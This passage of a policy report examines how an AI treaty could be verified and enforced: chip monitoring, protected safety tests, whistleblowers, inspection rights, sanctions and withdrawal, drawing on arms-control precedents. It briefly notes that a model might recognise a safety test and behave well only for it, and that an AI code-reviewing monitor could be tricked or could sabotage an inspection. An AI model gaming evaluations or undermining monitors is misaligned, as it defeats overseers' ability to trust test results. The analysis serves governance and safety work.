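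Ansari cites an estimate that meters inside new chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of those chips were in use. Each country would also have to believe that nobody had planted a back door in the design or at the factory. Some versions would let an authority switch chips off remotely, and many governments would refuse to give a foreign body such power over their economies.

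### Proving that a test result is genuine

A safety test is worthless to another country if the developer tests one model and uses a different one. The inspector also needs to keep the test questions secret, so that the developer can't train the model to pass, while the developer needs to protect the model's weights. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that keeps data private even from the chip's owner, could meet both needs:

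1. The two sides agree on the software that will run the test.
2. The developer loads the model into the protected area, and the inspector loads the questions.
3. The chip runs the test and releases the score, along with a signed hash of the model and its code.
4. The inspector later compares this hash with one from the model that customers or staff are using.

Matching hashes show that the models are the same without revealing either side's secrets. According to Lawfare, similar techniques could let the United States and China confirm other facts about each other's private data.

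The hardware is not yet good enough for rivals to depend on. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) finds that AI chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats their products should withstand. Under a treaty, the party suspected of cheating may own the building that houses the chips, which would give it the access needed for such attacks. Ansari considers today's protected modes better suited to tasks on a single chip than to training runs on thousands.

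Mathematical proofs could replace trust in the chip. A zero-knowledge proof lets an inspector verify that a computation was correct without seeing the data behind it, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies the computation required as the main obstacle. Methods that need less computation give only statistical confidence or require trusted hardware.

Developers often make routine updates to a model between its safety test and its release, and even a tiny change produces a completely different hash. A treaty would therefore have to require a record of every version and specify how much change requires a new test. Until the technology improves, inspectors could watch the developer's staff run the tests, or embedded evaluators could run them. These people would see more than a hash, so the developer would have to trust them with secrets.

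Even a genuine result gives a false picture of the danger if the model recognised the test and behaved well for it.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

People can reveal projects that sensors miss. Scher and Thiergart propose letting inspectors interview AI researchers in neutral places, with immunity and guarantees of safety for the researchers. Questions would cover only treaty compliance, which limits what inspectors learn about other work. Whistleblowers would have secure ways to report violations and could receive asylum. Governments could set up both programmes within a year because neither needs new technology.

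The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would extend asylum to whistleblowers' families, give them safe passage out of the country, and make it a violation to disclose a whistleblower's identity without authorisation. Under Article X of the treaty, credible information could lead to a challenge inspection of a suspected site. Paying whistleblowers could also help. The American financial regulator gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

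A larger secret project is more likely to be exposed. If each of 500 workers had a one in 500 chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decided independently, the chance of exposure that year would be 63 percent. With 50 workers, it would be about 10 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because real workers influence one another and a government can threaten their families. The comparison suggests that whistleblowers will become less useful as AI systems replace researchers, because a secret project will need fewer people.

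### The harder task of checking research

The experiments behind frontier models can be very small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of those innovations with fewer than eight H100 chips, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. At the halt agreement's prices, eight chips cost about $250,000 and would do that much computing in less than four days. Aaron Scher of MIRI, who wrote the paper, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

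Other facts make the task more feasible. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, so serious developers must eventually test them on more chips. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI. Most would probably stop if the work became a crime. Scher expects total effort to fall to 1–10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

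The paper lists 28 ways to check or discourage banned research. For secret projects, Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would work best. Known AI organisations could accept more intrusive checks:

- An AI system reads all their code and reports only possible violations, so human inspectors don't see the rest.
- Auditors work inside the organisation, as If Anyone Builds It's *Article IX* also proposes.
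- Inspectors test models for improvements that permitted work cannot explain.
- Software reviews every training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods.

The last check would be especially valuable. A secret team might discover a better training method on eight chips, but it could not use the method in a large monitored data centre without risking exposure. To avoid that risk, it would also need a large hidden cluster, which satellites are more likely to find than eight chips.

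The automated code reader also has weaknesses. Inspectors must be sure that it examines every piece of code, that nobody can trick it and that it does not sabotage the inspection. A tool that searches researchers' work for forbidden ideas could also be used for political repression, as Scher acknowledges.

Checking compliance becomes much harder if AI systems can do the research themselves. A secret project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model, and it could run as many copies of the model as its chips allowed. Monitoring the use of existing models may raise fewer legal objections than monitoring researchers, but it would have to cover small clusters, and it would expose lawful users' requests unless software screened them privately.

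### What a halt and a safety-standards treaty each need

The two kinds of treaty would give inspectors different work:

| | Halt at 10²⁴ FLOP | Safety-standards treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden chips | Find clusters of little more than 16 chips | Find clusters large enough for frontier training |
| Known chips | Show that no large training run is taking place | Show that declared runs followed the agreed safeguards |
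| Test results | Needed mainly for exceptions | Needed for every covered model |
| Internal use of models | Detect AI systems doing banned research | Detect use during a waiting period |
| Research | Check large areas of AI research | Check only narrow prohibitions, such as work on biological weapons |
| Fallback if the tools fail | Switch the chips off | Give people full access to the developer |

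A halt is a simpler rule than a set of safety standards, but checking it requires a far more thorough search. Under a safety-standards treaty, most developers would train openly, and a frontier run needs a cluster that satellites can usually detect. Martin and Kelly have good reason to think inspectors could audit compliance with such a treaty, at least for test results and written records.

Internal use would be harder to audit. If a developer may sell a new model during its waiting period, the same chips could run it for a customer and, a second later, for an engineer designing the next model. A power sensor or a limit on the links between chips would not distinguish the two uses, so inspectors would depend on the developer's records or an embedded evaluator.

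A halt could begin before most of the verification technology was ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a review by a self-described non-expert, argues that a training pause today would probably mean closing data centres. Better tools would allow them to reopen for permitted work, making a halt much less expensive.

### How ready the tools are

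Scher and Thiergart published their estimates of development times in November 2024. Two years later, most of the tools that protect secrets are still designs, pilots or small experiments:

| Tool | What the inspector learns | Estimate in 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and visits | Number and location of chips | Less than a year | Needs political agreement, not new technology |
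| Chips that report their location | General area | 2–4 years | Ansari expects a software version soon |
| Limits on links between chips | Wiring and data rates | Less than a year | Possible with outside equipment; advances in training weaken it |
| Repeating declared work | Whether sampled jobs match | 1–5 years | Amodo is building a pilot |
| Recognising work by its power use | Pattern of electricity use | Less than 2 years | Successful test on one chip |
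| Monitors attached to chips | Whether the operator kept the rules | 2–5 years | Ansari knows of no working prototype |
| Protected safety tests | Score and hash | 1–4 years | Existing chips have security gaps |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What people know about violations | Less than a year | Needs political agreement, not new technology |

Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that inspectors could verify some agreements with existing hardware, and could verify rules on data centres within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Ansari is more cautious and finds that the hardware a treaty most needs is also the least mature. The assessments differ partly because governments can begin with inspectors and outside sensors, without waiting for new chips. Ansari also warns that hardware controls depend on there being few chipmakers, so the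 tools might arrive too late if production spread to more countries while they were being developed.

The verification effort has been small. About 40 people attended what Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* calls the first workshop of its kind on verifying AI treaties. Cost estimates for the location servers and the network device suggest that money for prototypes is a minor obstacle.

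Staff could cost much more. Inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons bodies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to AMC Insights (2026). Paying 500 inspectors $1 million a year each would cost $500 million, less than 1 percent of Anthropic's expected annual revenue, so a levy on developers could cover it. AMC Insights also expects that inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures, because AI capabilities change every six to 24 months.

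Sceptics can fairly say that none of these tools would reliably catch a determined state. But Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws on nuclear arms control to warn against planning only for the worst case. The chance of detection a treaty needs depends on how much a cheater could gain. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, it ranged from 50 to 96 percent without added penalties.

Several weak detection methods can be strong in combination. If each method had an independent 30 percent chance of exposing a secret project, three together would have a 66 percent chance, six would have 88 percent, and nine would have about 96 percent. But the methods are not fully independent, since a government that hid a data centre from satellites would probably control its electricity records too. Whistleblowers add more because their ability to expose a project does not depend on the size of the building.

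Technical cooperation can begin before a treaty. Panda proposes an exchange between verification experts and wants the technical work done before there is a political opening. In November, twelve researchers, including Chinese and American scholars, published a joint study of the possibilities and limits of verification. Shih, Song and colleagues argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate. A joint trial in one data centre would be a modest next step, letting engineers from each country try to defeat the other's sensors before anything depended on them.

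Negotiators could also begin with the rules that are easiest to check. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They did not resolve the dispute, and the treaty they signed that August left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. A similar AI treaty would limit the largest training runs first and leave small experiments alone. Better algorithms would gradually make those experiments more dangerous, so the parties would have to extend the treaty much sooner than the nuclear powers did.

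## How a treaty would handle breaches, outsiders and changing technology

A treaty imposing a halt and one setting safety standards would limit different activities, but they would need many of the same clauses. Both would have to settle who runs the treaty, when it takes effect, who may inspect what, how to deal with parties that break the rules and states that don't join, and how to change limits that no longer work. Earlier treaties on weapons and the ozone layer offer precedents for all of these clauses, though most would be harder to apply to AI.

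### The supervising body and its votes

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 created a permanent organisation in The Hague, the OPCW, to supervise the treaty. The parties elect the OPCW's 41-member executive council for two-year terms. Each region has a quota of seats, some of which normally go to the countries with the region's largest chemical industries. Substantive decisions need the votes of two thirds of the council's members, or 28, and no country has a veto.

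After investigators concluded that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021. Russia had repeatedly vetoed action against Syria in the UN Security Council, but it could not block the suspension because no party has a veto under the convention.

An AI council could similarly reserve seats for the countries with the most computing power. But dozens of countries have large chemical industries, whereas nearly all frontier AI developers are in the United States and China. If a majority outvoted either country, that country might leave. The MIRI agreement avoids this risk with its two vetoes, while the draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts it. Negotiators could also vary the voting rules by subject, so that each of the two countries could veto a new limit on its developers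 but not an inspection.

### When the treaty starts

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, according to the website of the law journal DJILP. Hungary was the 65th country to ratify, in late 1996, which set the start date at 29 April 1997. Another 22 countries joined before then, and the United States ratified four days before the deadline. Countries that joined late would have missed helping to set up the new organisation, and American chemical companies faced limits on their trade with members if the United States stayed out.

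The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. The United States and China, both among the 44, signed it in 1996 but have not ratified it, so the treaty is still not in force thirty years later.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. An AI treaty could set a similar threshold based on shares of computing power. But if the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China, as Parrack estimates, America and its allies could probably meet even an 85 percent threshold without China. The treaty would therefore have to name both countries as required ratifiers, at the risk that one of them never ratifies.

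### Inspection rights

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A party that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The Soviet Union helped write the convention, joined it, and then expanded a secret weapons programme. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and nobody from outside had the right to check. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

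Governments later spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would expose companies' secrets without catching cheats. Sceptics make the same argument about AI. It is strongest for small experiments, which, like biological research, need little space and mostly lawful equipment. Large training runs are much easier to find.

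In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty relied heavily on inspectors, who watched the missiles being destroyed and visited bases. According to Scher and colleagues, inspectors also stood guard outside former missile factories, where they could weigh and sometimes x-ray departing vehicles but could not go inside. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

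Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, after thirteen years, although its missile ban had no end date. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a prohibited missile, and it left the treaty in 2019. Continued inspections might not have caught the missile, since they covered only declared sites, but an AI treaty should not let its inspection rights expire before its limits do. Guards at a gate would also be less useful for AI, because they could count the chips entering and leaving a site but would not see a finished model being sent out over a network.

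Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another party's territory. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a visit is blocked only if three quarters of the members of the convention's council, or 31 of 41, vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Under the MIRI agreement, either the United States or China could block a visit alone.

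Under the timetable in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives at its point of entry. It can then dispute the site's boundary, but it must let the team into the site within 108 hours of that arrival. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006) shows the slowest inspection ending 192 hours after arrival, so the procedure takes at most eight and a half days from the notice.

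In more than 25 years, no government has requested a challenge inspection, though several have accused others of cheating. A visit that found nothing would help a guilty country, and a request might reveal how the accuser got its information or provoke a request in return. Both halt drafts allow up to 20 such inspections a year in each country. If rivals routinely used several every year, a request would look less like an accusation.

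Negotiators of an AI treaty could not copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's protections for secrets. The convention lets the inspected country cover its computers and log them off. This is reasonable when inspectors are looking for nerve gas, but it would hide the evidence of a training run. Inspectors also may not search people or private cars leaving the site, although a storage drive holding a model fits in a pocket. Both draft halt treaties let officials search people and vehicles as they leave.

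### Answering a breach

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and requires them to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's board can report a violation to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. In Iran's case, this took four years and four months. An opposition group exposed a secret enrichment site in August 2002, the board reported Iran in February 2006, and the first UN sanctions followed that December. Enriching uranium for a bomb took long enough that diplomats could tolerate some delay, but a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could complete about 18 training runs of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same period.

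The two halt drafts set much shorter deadlines. A government accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

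The MIRI agreement and the *If Anyone Builds It* draft set nearly identical conditions for an attack. Any party may act alone if it has "credible evidence" that a state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, is developing or about to develop superintelligence in violation of the rules. Except in an emergency, it must first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. An attack must be necessary and proportionate, must not aim at conquest or a change of government, and must stop when the threat is gone. The attacker must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

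Scher and colleagues put this in writing because they think deterrence is essential to the agreement and works better when everyone knows the consequences. They also argue that states already use force against dangerous technology when they feel threatened, so written conditions could help prevent abuse. Their precedents include Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

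The clause has serious legal problems. It invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Some lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer would extend it to a project that might become dangerous in a year. Under Article 103, the Charter overrides any other treaty, so the parties could not legalise such strikes by agreeing to them, nor could they waive the rights of a country that had never joined.

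A government could also abuse the clause. The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey each to act alone to restore the constitutional order of Cyprus. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974, and its troops are still in the north of the island. The halt drafts forbid occupation, but under the MIRI agreement the United States or China could veto any finding that its own attack was unjustified. Honest mistakes are possible too. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

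The threat of a strike would be least credible against the leading powers, where deterrence would matter most, because attacking a data centre in the United States, China or Russia could start a nuclear war. The clause would therefore mainly deter weaker countries. Deterring the leading powers would depend on the prospect of a rival resuming the race and on trade penalties that would also hurt the countries imposing them.

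A safety-standards treaty could work without a clause authorizing force. If a country refused inspections, the treaty's parties could close their markets to its models and stop selling it chips. These penalties would suit a late incident report or a skipped test much better than a threat of bombing, though they might not deter a government that hoped for a decisive lead in AI.

### Outsiders and shared benefits

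The Montreal Protocol penalized countries that stayed out by restricting their trade with members. Under the original text in UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol's entry into force. The current text, the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), also bans exports of the chemicals to non-members and extends the import ban to listed products that contain them. A non-member can avoid the bans by following the rules and submitting data to prove it. A member that rejects the controls on a chemical counts as a non-member for that chemical.

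Every UN member state eventually joined. The trade bans were one reason, along with financial aid and the availability of substitutes.

The halt drafts would apply the same pressure through chips. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders, though the MIRI agreement would let outsiders rent monitored chips inside member countries. These restrictions would work well against a country that must import its chips, but less well against China, which is building its own supply chain. They could not stop anyone from using open-weight models already online. A single outsider with enough chips could also build the system that a halt is meant to prevent, whereas the ozone layer could tolerate a few small countries outside the protocol.

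An exemption for outsiders that follow the rules would be especially useful in an AI treaty. If an American president accepted the treaty's limits but the Senate would not ratify it, other countries could keep trading with the United States as long as inspectors confirmed its compliance.

Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but could not join as a state without China's agreement. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States, although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar arrangement could cover its chip factories, but it would be more delicate because China would help run the supervising body and would want to know what the inspectors saw.

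Treaties also attract members by offering them benefits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, which helped bring in 191 parties. The treaty also let Iran build enrichment plants that it described as civilian, although the same machines can make fuel for a bomb. AI chips present the same difficulty, since a cluster that serves a hospital can also train a forbidden model.

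The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals ten extra years to comply and a fund to pay for the change. It states that their ability to comply depends on that aid. If the aid falls short, a country can report that it is unable to comply, and the other parties cannot start proceedings against it before their next meeting.

An AI treaty could copy the fund but not the delay, because a country with a ten-year exemption would attract developers that wanted to avoid the rules. The benefits would have to take another form, such as guaranteed access to existing models and to computing time in monitored data centres. Many governments at the Barbados summit wanted such computing power. The treaty should include the guarantee, so that the United States or China could not withdraw it during an unrelated dispute.

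### Changing the limits

The Montreal Protocol's parties can tighten the schedule for a chemical the treaty already lists without ratifying a new text. A proposal must circulate for at least six months before the meeting where the parties vote on it. If they cannot reach consensus, the proposal needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The change then binds every party, normally six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that accept it.

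This procedure helped make a modest treaty strict. The 1987 text would have halved the use of CFCs, the main group of chemicals it controlled, by the end of the century. By 1992 the parties had agreed to end CFC use in developed countries from 1996, apart from essential uses.

The same procedure would be too slow for AI because a change takes at least a year. By then, developers could get three to sixty times as much out of any given limit, according to estimates used by the MIRI drafters and Barnett. Both halt drafts therefore rely on the director-general's thirty-day emergency changes. Under the MIRI agreement, keeping such a change requires the consent of every council member. The book's draft allows 24 hours to seek consensus, followed by a majority vote.

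The United States or China could still block a permanent change under the MIRI rule, and the old limit would stay in place as it became weaker. A schedule of cuts agreed in advance would reverse the effect of the veto. The Montreal Protocol has such a schedule for HFCs, a group of greenhouse gases. Most developed countries must reduce their use to 60 percent of a baseline from 2024, 30 percent from 2029 and 15 percent from 2036. An AI treaty could lower its training limit by two thirds every year unless the council agreed to hold it steady. A veto would then let the scheduled cut go ahead, which would keep the limit strict.

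However, a fixed schedule could be wrong. If progress slowed, the falling limit would soon restrict harmless models. The ozone negotiators had a better measure, because scientists could calculate how much ozone each chemical destroys. Nobody can make a comparable calculation of how dangerous a model is.

American law may be another obstacle. After the Montreal Protocol took effect, its parties made a decision about exemptions for a pesticide, and in 2006 a federal appeals court refused to treat that decision as law it could enforce. Congress would probably have to give an agency the power to adopt new AI limits when the treaty body set them.

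### Leaving the treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after the IAEA had demanded access to two suspected nuclear waste sites. It suspended the notice that June, one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it needed to wait only that one remaining day, and withdrew. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions five days later, but North Korea kept its weapons and built more.

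Three months' notice of withdrawal would be far too short for AI, because a country with 100,000 chips could complete a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the notice expired. Both halt drafts require twelve months' notice, during which the departing country must disable its larger chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or hand them over. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they readily found in earlier treaties. A government that wanted to race would probably ignore the requirement. It might also deter honest governments from joining if leaving meant losing their AI industries.

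Scher and colleagues also mention ways to make leaving physically difficult. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Important data centres could be located in other countries, which could then seize them. But each method would give foreign governments power over hospitals, banks and armies that depended on the chips.

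### A suspected data centre in a member country

To see how the clauses would work together, suppose that a member of the MIRI agreement other than the United States or China has hidden 10,000 H100 chips in a building it calls an aluminium smelter to explain its steady power use. At the chip speed used in the earlier examples, the site performs about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day.

The agreement sets the five days for an explanation and the 24 hours for access. The other intervals in the table are assumptions, except the five days for sanctions, which matches the time the Security Council took to respond to North Korea's test.

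| Day | Event | Total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The secret run begins | 0 |
| 3 | The run passes the agreement's limit | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 14 | A satellite detects unusual cooling, and a technician contacts the whistleblower channel | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 21 | American analysts are confident enough to make a formal complaint | 7.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 26 | The accused government explains that it has upgraded the smelter | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |
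| 27 | The United States and China approve an inspection | 9.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 28 | Access is due, and the government refuses | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 33 | Other countries impose sanctions | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

The refusal comes after four weeks, and three of those pass before anyone makes a complaint, so better detection would save more time than faster diplomacy. The accuser could save a few days by requesting an inspection at once, since the agreement doesn't require it to wait for an explanation. If the council took a day to approve the request, access would be due on day 23. Under the chemical weapons timetable, inspectors notified on day 21 would get in by day 26 at the latest, without needing American or Chinese approval.

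The refusal would not prove that the government was training a model, because the building might house a codebreaking centre or a weapons laboratory. A treaty could let such a government reassure its neighbours by cutting the building's power while the dispute continued, instead of admitting inspectors. Any training would stop, and inspectors at the substation could confirm the cut without seeing inside. The owner of a real smelter could not accept a power cut, because the metal in the cells starts to solidify within hours, but could show inspectors the molten aluminium.

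How urgently the other countries must act depends on how much computing a dangerous system needs, which nobody knows. On day 33 the hidden run would be slightly larger than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which GPT-4 had already passed in 2023. Better methods would make the new model more capable than GPT-4, but probably not more capable than the best models already in public use. Bombing the site then would be hard to justify as proportionate, even under the agreement's presumption that the government is trying to build superintelligence.

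If a breakout needed a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 10,000 chips would take about two years and five months, which would give sanctions and negotiation time to work. With 100,000 chips, the same run would take 87 days, leaving less than eight weeks after the sanctions began. A secret training method ten times as efficient would let 10,000 chips finish in the same 87 days. Estimates of training time would also be a poor guide to the danger if the chips were running copies of an existing model to do AI research.

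If the site were in China or the United States, the host could veto the inspection on day 27. The other country would have only its own intelligence and the threat of resuming development. Under the book's draft, the full fifteen-member council could order the visit with eight votes, but the host could still refuse to let the inspectors in.

A safety-standards treaty would usually leave more time, because its inspectors would be looking for runs near the frontier and this site would need years to complete one. Its parties could begin by suspending chip sales and demanding registration of the site. Under either treaty, the parties would have fewer options once the run had finished, because the government could copy the model to a drive and move it to another city. Inspectors would then have to search for a file and the few chips needed to run it.
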